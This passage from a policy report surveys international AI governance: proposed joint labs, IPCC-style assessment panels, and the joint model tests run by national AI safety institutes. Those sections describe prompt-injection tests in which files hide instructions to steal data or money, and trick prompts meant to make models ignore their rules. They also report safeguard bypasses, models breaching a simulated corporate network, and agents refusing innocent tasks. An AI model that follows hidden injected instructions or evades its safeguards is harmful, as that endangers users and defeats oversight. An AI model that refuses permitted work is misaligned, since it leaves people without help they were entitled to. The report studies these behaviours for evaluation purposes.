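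Juijn and colleagues propose renting the chips to companies and universities if the research fails. This would recover some of the money, but probably much less than the purchase price, because AI chips go out of date quickly.

### What the EU has set up

European leaders have adopted the name "CERN for AI" more readily than the design. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025 she announced a €20 billion fund for very large data centres called "AI gigafactories" and described the partnership behind them as "akin to a CERN for AI". The initial plan was for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's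 shared supercomputers, so that it could support the gigafactories.

Four gigafactories would contain about 400,000 chips, the same number as in the think tank's plan, which called for 200,000 superchips with two chips each. So the EU plans to build roughly the amount of hardware the think tank recommended, but without the institution meant to use it. Separate groups of companies and public bodies would run the sites and provide computing power to many customers. These groups would have no common chief scientist or shared duty to work on trustworthy AI.

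The research side is much smaller. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million. RAISE is a virtual institute that connects researchers and helps them get data and computing power instead of bringing them together in one place. Much of its purpose is to help scientists in other fields use AI. Its pilot budget is about one three-hundredth of what Juijn and colleagues asked for.

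Neither programme replaces the AI Act, which applies to companies that sell AI in Europe whether or not Europe builds its own frontier model.

### Would it make the race faster?

A joint project would add another developer competing for chips and researchers, and other developers may speed up to stay ahead. The risk is greatest for a project meant partly to catch up with the United States and China, such as the European one.

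A defender of the European design could reply that the companies are already developing AI as fast as they can, and that a rival laboratory with a fraction of their money would hardly change their plans. This is probably true, but it also means the companies would have little reason to copy the laboratory's caution. To make them safer, the laboratory would have to find a safety method so cheap or effective that they would want to use it anyway.

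A monopoly would deal with the race more directly. Forethought argues that a project with no close competitor could pause for a few months at dangerous moments, while a company with close rivals would risk losing its lead if it did. To get that far ahead, however, the project would begin with much larger training runs. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner but thinks the extra control would be worth it. If the founders then failed to agree on a pause, they would have sped up AGI without getting the benefit that was meant to justify it.

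Countries outside the monopoly might also keep racing. Forethought would invite China to buy shares and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But China would have to stop its own frontier training and depend on an organisation in which the United States held most of the votes. The Soviet Union rejected a similar bargain in 1946. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes to avoid this problem by having both countries back the same laboratory.

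Theft could also undo the lead, because anyone who copied a joint model's weights would benefit from every member's investment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from hostile states without government help. This is a good reason for governments to help with security, but they can do that without owning the developer. Government ownership would not guarantee good security. The project proposed by Juijn and colleagues would at first protect its most sensitive work at the third and fourth of RAND's five security levels, and only the fifth is meant to stop the best-resourced state attackers.

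### Who would control the only project?

A single organisation with the world's most capable AI could become extremely powerful, and so could anyone who took it over. Forethought considers this one of the main drawbacks of a joint project compared with well-regulated private companies. It still prefers a joint project to one run by the US government alone, because each member would have a reason to stop the others from seizing control.

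Under its plan, half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

These measures would make a takeover harder, but they have gaps. Splitting the encrypted weights protects a stored model, but a running model needs its weights in memory. Unless the model ran in a secure enclave, a government that seized the data centre might be able to copy the weights. The United States could also try to disable the kill switches in data centres on its own territory. The other founders would have to notice quickly and trust that their switches still worked.

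Joint ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because governments would supervise a developer they own. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too lenient with the industry. A joint AI developer would need a regulator that did not share its budget or goals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers domestic regulation and a US-led allied partnership as separate options. It also asks how governments can be sure that no unsafe or secret frontier training happens without their oversight, a question that applies to government projects too.

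### One project or several attempts?

Separate developers may try different ways of making AI safe, and one may find a method that the others missed. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five teams has a 20 percent chance of finding a method that works. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single team.

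But if every team also trains frontier models, each may cause a disaster. If each of five teams has a 5 percent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. Five developers would then be more likely than one to find a safety method, but a disaster would also be more than four times as likely. The benefit also depends on the successful team sharing its method, whereas a serious accident could affect everyone.

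Private competition may not provide five independent attempts. Juijn and colleagues complain that companies mostly copy one another's strategies, so the same flaw could make them all fail. Their proposed institution would run several research programmes to provide more variety. This could work, but programmes under the same leadership are not fully independent either, because a director who misjudges an approach can cut off its compute.

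Governments could allow only one or a few organisations to train the most capable models, while many universities and public laboratories did safety research on older or smaller ones. Some safety problems appear only in the newest models, so a few outside teams would still need access to those.

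## Can a shared scientific assessment guide governments without binding them?

A scientific panel, whose members review published research and try to agree on what it shows, is probably the cheapest joint institution proposed for AI. The best-known example is the IPCC, the climate panel that two UN agencies founded in 1988. It now has 195 member governments but cannot order anyone to cut emissions.

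### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Each IPCC assessment consists of three long reports and a synthesis. One working group covers the physical science of climate change, another covers its effects and how people can adapt, and another covers ways to limit it. Their reports all go through the same steps:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the leaders of each working group choose the authors, aiming for a mix of regions, disciplines and experience. The authors are volunteers.
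2. The authors write a first draft based mainly on published studies. Any interested expert can register to comment on it.
3. The authors revise the draft and add a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
4. Governments comment in writing on the final version of the summary.
5. Government delegates meet and discuss the summary line by line until they agree on all of it. The authors attend to make sure that every change fits the full report, which the governments then accept without going through it line by line.

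The IPCC chose 743 authors and editors from about 2,827 nominations for its Sixth Assessment, which ended in 2023 (IPCC, 2024). The Fifth Assessment received more than 142,000 comments by Frazier's count, and the Sixth received 206,478 (IPCC, 2024). The authors answer the comments on both drafts in writing, and the IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, comments and answers.

The IPCC (2024) describes the approval of its reports as a dialogue between the scientists who write them and the governments that use them. A government that dislikes a finding can argue for softer wording, but only in front of the scientists and the other delegations. After approving the summary, it can hardly dismiss the text as somebody else's opinion. Frazier accepts that this process weakens some findings but thinks the credibility justifies this.

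### Why Frazier prefers a panel to a laboratory

Frazier prefers an IPCC for AI to a CERN for AI mainly because it requires less of its members. AI researchers are scattered across companies and universities, and a panel doesn't require them to move. A country that would never share its chips or its best engineers with a foreign laboratory might still send an expert to a meeting.

Frazier also thinks governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to produce. When countries were deciding how to organise climate assessments, American officials did not want to leave the subject to an organisation made up mainly of scientists. He expects governments to feel the same way about AI, and to look for reasons to ignore a panel that shuts them out.

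Frazier would not copy the IPCC's funding model. About 25 countries fund the IPCC voluntarily, and most of its budget goes on flights to meetings. IPCC authors have described the work as unsustainable, even though six or seven years usually pass between assessments. An AI panel would have to report much more often, and AI experts can earn more elsewhere. He therefore wants the panel to spend money on recruiting experts and on the equipment they need to analyse the latest research. That is sensible, but it reduces the panel's cost advantage, and a panel that reran experiments to check them would start to become a laboratory.

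### Losing the largest funder

Frazier warned that an organisation with so few donors is fragile. In 2017 the first Trump administration withheld $2 million from the IPCC, nearly half of its annual operating costs, and other countries had to make up the difference.

The second Trump administration went further in a memorandum of 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), which ordered federal agencies to leave 66 organisations and treaties, including the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal calculates that the United States had provided about $67 million over the IPCC's history, around 30 percent of all voluntary contributions. The United States paid nothing in 2025, missed a full meeting of the panel for the first time, and nominated no authors for the Seventh Assessment.

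The IPCC's work has continued. Carbon Brief found 55 authors from American institutions on the new reports, and American universities and charities are raising money for travel. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* reports that the remaining governments agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December 2026. A panel that loses its largest funder can keep working with volunteers for some time, whereas a laboratory might have to switch off its computers.

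The IPCC's more serious problem is that governments cannot agree on when to publish its reports. The scientists in charge proposed finishing all three by September 2028, in time for UN climate talks that November. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several other countries want two of them in 2029. By October 2026 governments had failed six times in a row to agree on a schedule, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*, and in December they postponed the decision again. Robert Vautard, one of the scientists in charge, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that such decisions usually take minutes.

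Some supporters of the earlier date accuse oil producers of stalling. Russia's economy ministry replies that timing the reports to suit negotiations would threaten the IPCC's independence. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, argues that a faster process would exclude people from poorer countries. Her objection deserves an answer, since poorer countries have fewer reviewers. But the consensus rule allows a few governments, whatever their motives, to hold up science they could not refute.

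### The ozone panels and their treaty

Scientific advice about the ozone layer got results more quickly and directly informed a treaty. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

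The treaty also required governments to review these limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from expert panels on the science, environmental effects, and available technology and its costs. The first panels reported in 1989. In 1990 governments replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

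They could move this fast because, under an unusual rule, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers if consensus fails. The new limit then binds every member without further ratification. Only adding a new chemical requires ratification. By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals covered, and the science panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

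The IPCC's scientific assessments do not bind governments. Its first assessment helped bring about the UN's 1992 climate treaty, and its later findings contributed to the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. But each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, and the other members cannot vote to tighten it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990.

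Law explains only part of the difference between ozone and climate policy. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell, whereas fossil fuels power most of the world economy. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol also set binding limits for developed countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. In addition to binding limits, the ozone treaty set a date by which governments had to review the evidence and gave them a quick way to act on it.

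Assessment can change behaviour before the law requires it. In March 1988 a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced that it would stop producing them, going well beyond the 50 percent cut required by the Montreal Protocol. However, the US Senate had approved the treaty the day before the panel reported, so DuPont already knew its market would shrink. The science seems to have changed the company's plans partly because regulation was already on the way.

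The ozone case also complicates Frazier's cycle, in which research comes before regulation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They began with a moderate limit and a timetable for revising it.

### Two panels for AI

There are now two international assessments of AI. The older one, the International AI Safety Report, came out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain, where governments asked for a review of the science on the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, chairs it. An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and the second, with more than 100 contributing experts, in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who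 comment on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and covers more topics, including jobs, education and human rights as well as safety. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025, through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). A July 2025 draft of the resolution limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, which would exclude weapons.

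The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in a separate vote in February 2026, by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and will serve for three years, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The founding resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

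| | IPCC | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the final wording | Governments, for the summaries | The experts | The chair and writers | The members, by broad consensus |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | Up to four years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year |
| Where governments take up the findings | UN climate talks | Meetings that can tighten binding limits | AI summits | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

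Neither AI assessment gives governments the line-by-line approval that Frazier considers valuable. Without it, governments can't weaken or delay findings as easily, but they can more easily say that they never agreed to them.

### What they found about safeguards

The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes safeguards as improving but still unreliable. Users now find it harder to get harmful answers from a model, but can sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. An update in November 2025 had reached a similar conclusion, reporting that skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though the frameworks are mostly voluntary.

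The UN panel published its first output, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, on 1 July 2026. The panel writes that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems do not yet exist, and that science cannot guarantee that such systems will follow instructions. It rates developers' ability to prevent misuse as insufficient even for models that stay on the company's own servers, and as almost nonexistent for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain those models to remove the safeguards. Some developers now hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

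The agreement between the two assessments is only partly reassuring. They share a chair and draw on much of the same research, so neither independently confirms the other. The UN members also promise only a "broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every statement.

### Has any government acted on them?

The best example is the International AI Safety Report's indirect influence on California law. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report used the International AI Safety Report as one of its sources. Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, then drew on the experts' advice for a new bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that September. California might well have passed a similar law without the international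 report, since Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models for more than a year before it came out.

It is too early to tell whether the UN panel's assessment will guide governments. They received its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects a full report in 2027. UN News (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments at the launch "do not wait". In an interview with UN News (2026), Ressa called the UN the body that could deal with AI but asked whether its member states would act.

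Countries had already begun to want a climate treaty before the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and the UN had asked the IPCC for material that a treaty could use. Countries signed the treaty less than two years after the assessment came out. The Global Dialogue has no comparable treaty in preparation, so a government that accepts everything in the UN panel's report still has to decide for itself how to respond.

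### Can a panel keep up?

An IPCC-style timetable of about six years would be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the tasks would become about 1,200 times longer in six years. The trend may not last that long, but a six-year assessment would describe obsolete systems. Over a single year, the tasks would become roughly three to eight times longer, so even an annual report may be out of date before the next one appears.

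Both AI assessments have tried to work faster. Bengio's team published two short updates in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and the other on safeguards. The UN panel produced its preliminary report within five months of its members' appointment, and it plans short briefs on particular subjects between its main reports. This pace leaves little time for review as extensive as the IPCC's. Choosing speed over more extensive review is probably right for AI, provided that the writers correct their mistakes just as quickly.

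In 2023, Ho and colleagues doubted that a politically representative commission could reach a useful consensus about such a fast-moving field, and suggested that smaller, less official panels might do better. They also worried that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess, whereas one IPCC report had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. They proposed holding workshops, publishing research agendas and writing a common set of definitions before attempting a full assessment. The literature has grown since then, but faster assessments rely more on work that few other researchers have checked.

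### Who holds the data?

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere for themselves. The United States failed to report its emissions to the UN in 2025, but the climate researcher Robbie Andrew told Carbon Brief that outsiders can get "pretty close" to the official carbon dioxide figures. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, although no country admitted to making it. After they traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell.

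An AI panel cannot examine an unreleased model. The UN panel complains that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. An assessment of published research has the same bias. If a company publishes three reassuring test results and withholds a worrying one, even a careful panel may conclude that the model is fairly safe.

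IPCC authors may use research that has not been peer reviewed, including industry reports, but the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* makes them responsible for checking its quality. This works when they can compare a company's figures with other evidence, but for frontier models there is often none. National testing institutes can supply some of this evidence. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also keep databases of AI incidents, but these can include only reported incidents. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents.

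### Whose evidence counts?

The IPCC's first assessment had roughly 100 authors, fewer than 20 of them from the Global South. For the Seventh Assessment, just over half of the lead authors and editors come from developing countries or countries in transition. The UN panel on AI started out more balanced than the IPCC did. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, while the United States and China, which build almost all the leading models, have two each.

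The panel can include members from more countries and still lack evidence about those countries. It acknowledges that most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking places. This is a problem for safety as well as fairness, because models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data. A fraud in East Africa might use a local language and a mobile payment service that tests in California don't cover, so a panel relying on published tests would know little about it.

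Frazier suggests that an international body could spend some of its money on regional AI research centres. The UN panel similarly points to national and regional safety institutes, and to joint doctoral programmes between universities. These would take years to produce results. In the meantime, the panel could ask existing institutes for tests in more languages.

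## What have national AI safety institutes achieved by testing models together?

A network of government testing bodies is the closest thing to a working international team on AI safety. Governments agreed on the idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its mission statement at its first meeting, in San Francisco that November. The members are the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office also enforces part of the EU's AI Act, but membership of the network gives no member power over developers.

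The network has since changed its name and narrowed its purpose, which its mission statement had described as advancing AI safety. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus on the science of testing and announces that Britain will coordinate the network. Earlier that year, Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, which are now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

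AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after a meeting in Seoul, still listed all ten members. The network is much looser than CERN. It has no laboratory, and its members' own staff do the work.

### Three joint tests

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the network published the results of three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | What they tested |
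|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | The United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages |
| Multilingual exercise, June 2025 | Every member except the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Every member except the United States | Several unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking skills |

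In the pilot, three institutes tested Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, on the same benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model. This mattered little because the institutes wanted to learn how to test together rather than discover anything new about Llama.

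On the maths problems, Singapore measured 89.9 percent correct and the United States 96.4 percent. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much they let the model write. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2 percent. Britain's was 94.8 percent, perhaps because its team had shown the model different worked examples.

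The reading comprehension scores differed even though nobody had made a mistake. The American team wrote detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous ability, a similar spread would mean that the same model needed them in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. Institutes therefore have to agree on how much effort to put into bringing out a model's abilities before they can agree on what those abilities are.

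### Ten languages and an AI judge

For the multilingual exercise, the institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They translated most of them into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia independently repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests. Another AI model judged the answers, and then people who knew the language checked its judgements.

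*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. Their safeguards were weakest against trick prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these acceptably. Surprisingly, the models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

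The AI judge disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The answer included legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human checker did not.

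Canada's annotators found a different kind of problem with a prompt that tested whether a model would help to infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. The network's members can share test prompts, but for some prompts each country needs its own standard for an acceptable response.

A single laboratory would struggle to hire people who could notice all this in ten languages. This is probably the best evidence that the network can do things its richest members could not easily do alone. Kenya's institute has far less computing power than Britain's, but it can judge whether an answer in Kiswahili makes sense. The results are only indicative, since most come from a single run and each language had few annotators.

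### Testing agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task using software tools, for example to read files or send emails. Singapore led the part of the agent exercise that covered fraud and leaks. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing hidden instructions to steal data or money.

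In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one agent passed about 46 percent of its tasks on average and the other about 23 percent. These figures look much worse than the multilingual results, but an agent could fail without doing anything harmful, by refusing an innocent task or, in some cases, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of innocent tasks because they could not carry them out properly.

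Canada's team found that an agent can also appear safe because it lacks skill. When the main task was innocent, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, even when the material contained hidden malicious instructions. The annotators think the agents were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. If so, agents will become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, and an institute that recorded only the pass rate would miss this.

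AI judges were also less reliable here than in the multilingual exercise. One judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. In one case the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent.

Britain's AISI led the hacking tests, with the EU's AI Office and Australia taking part. They ran two openly available models on 119 security puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and then each institute changed some of the settings. Most changes made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, made one of the models perform worse, but the report names one model in its analysis and the other in its summary.

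In the pilot, by contrast, different instructions had changed a score by almost ten points. Evaluators cannot tell from one test whether a setting will matter in another, so they have to try it first on a few typical tasks.

The institutes also found faults in the tests that someone looking only at the scores would have blamed on the model. Signs of a broken test environment appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One puzzle's instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

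### Cooperation without special access

The network turned some of these lessons into its first best-practice guidance, completed in 2026. This voluntary guidance describes how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model and keep proper records.

The joint exercises did not need legal powers because they required almost nothing from developers. Nearly all the models were free to download, and the results for most of them were anonymous, so companies had little to lose. The exercises show that government scientists from very different countries can agree on a method, check each other's work and admit mistakes without a treaty. However, they provide no evidence on whether a developer would let all ten members examine an unreleased model, or would delay a release because of their findings.

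The American and British institutes have gone further than the network as a whole. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the two companies signed legally non-binding agreements to give the American institute their models before and after release. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Joint testing of unreleased models is therefore possible, at least between two close allies that the developers trust.

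Models that anyone can download are still worth testing. AISI found that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A network that relied on downloadable models would therefore be roughly half a year behind on one of the most urgent risks. The joint exercises used even older models, such as Gemma 2, which Google released about a year before the multilingual results came out.

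France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time or money to first identify which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The joint exercises mostly informed decisions about testing itself, and no government was waiting for the results before deciding whether to allow a model.

### Britain's institute

AISI is the strongest member of the network. It is a directorate of a government department, not a regulator, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news article, puts its annual budget at about £66 million (nearly $90 million) and its 2025 government allotment at £240 million. Commentators put the American centre's budget at about $15 million. Based on these press figures, AISI's budget is very approximately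 six times as large. It is also less than half of what Anthropic expects to invest each year in its safety partnership with Accenture.

The American centre has an advantage because most of the leading developers are based in the United States. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

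Britain depends more on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, but they still consider it highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, recruiting skilled people despite lower government salaries, and writing testing tools that nonprofits around the world now use. The vulnerability figure comes from the annual report of AISI's own department, so it is not an independent measure.

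### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a result from Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company with valuable research to protect. AISI had spent five months building the network with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test. The network had separate systems for corporate work, management and research, with encrypted or signed traffic and automated protection on its computers. AISI had not planted a weakness in it. AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network but no login, and the model had to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password.

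OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours, presumably for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The models formed theories about the network, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier tests.

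AISI listed many reasons for caution. There were no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. AISI had switched off a Windows password protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the test easier than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed, so the evidence that models have improved is stronger than the evidence that AI can break into a well-defended network. AISI also believes the models could have done better with a bigger budget, better tools or human help.

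The test immediately changed official advice. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", and the agency urged them to review their risk assessments. That is a real achievement for AISI, which has no legal powers, but the advice was addressed to possible victims. AISI could not have ordered OpenAI to change or withhold either model.

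Zero Energy was British work, not a joint exercise. Another institute might have noticed the router mistake, just as comparing results in the pilot exposed the fault in Singapore's maths scores. But to repeat the test, that institute would need OpenAI's permission to run the same models without safeguards.

### The American block

Relying on developers' consent might not be enough to secure testing before release. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model in April and found that it was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic's decision had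 raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

A fuller explanation came out around 25 September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, says that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request may well predate the news, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The company said this was because only a set of American organisations could use the model.

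An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it did this with every new frontier model. This concern is reasonable, because a model that finds security flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so the delay leaves them exposed for longer. Securing US systems first also need not prevent Britain from testing a model before release, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before it was released in early September.

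On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Reuters article published in The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would again get the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. The reversal came about six weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

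The companies' own government blocked access through an informal request rather than a law. AISI's access was equally informal. It relied on the companies' goodwill, which the request was apparently enough to override for at least one model. An arrangement based on consent can end without anyone breaking a rule. It can also recover quickly, since restoring access took only some lobbying and no vote in Congress or Parliament.

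In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan cautions that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The article describes the restored access as preferential treatment for AISI and mentions no similar arrangement for the rest of the network. An institute in Canada or Kenya that wanted to test an unreleased American model would have to persuade the developer, and possibly the White House, with less money and experience to offer than AISI has.

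## Would the United States and China take part?

American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading AI models, so a joint institution without both countries would miss many of the systems it ought to study. In 2025, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed that the two governments jointly back one laboratory and make it the best in the world. The laboratory would build frontier models, which goes much further than joint safety research, but Goldstein and Salib's reasoning about the AI race also matters for more modest plans.

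### The case for one laboratory

Goldstein and Salib argue that if advanced AI gives its owner unassailable military power, the country in second place could face annihilation in a war. Once that country saw it was falling behind, it would have a strong reason to attack before its rival finished building it. Both countries would therefore be safer if they got the technology at the same time.

Treaties that limit weapons are the usual way to end an arms race. The New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear missile launchers, and both countries could spend the savings on something else. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose far more, because the models that could help its army could also speed up science and cure diseases. Goldstein and Salib think neither the United States nor China would agree to give it up.

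But an AI model is easier to share than a missile. Copying one costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up by sending it a copy. A promise to do this would not be credible, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory so good that neither country could do better alone.

The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would offer the highest pay and receive both governments' AI investment. It would make an American and a Chinese version of each base model, adapted to each country's politics and values. The countries would also split their inference compute (the chips that run finished models) roughly equally, because otherwise the country with more chips could run many more copies of the same model.

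As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead of its competitors, a country that left would lose access to the best models. Members could not fall behind, so neither the United States nor China would have to neglect safety to keep up.

### Would they stay in it?

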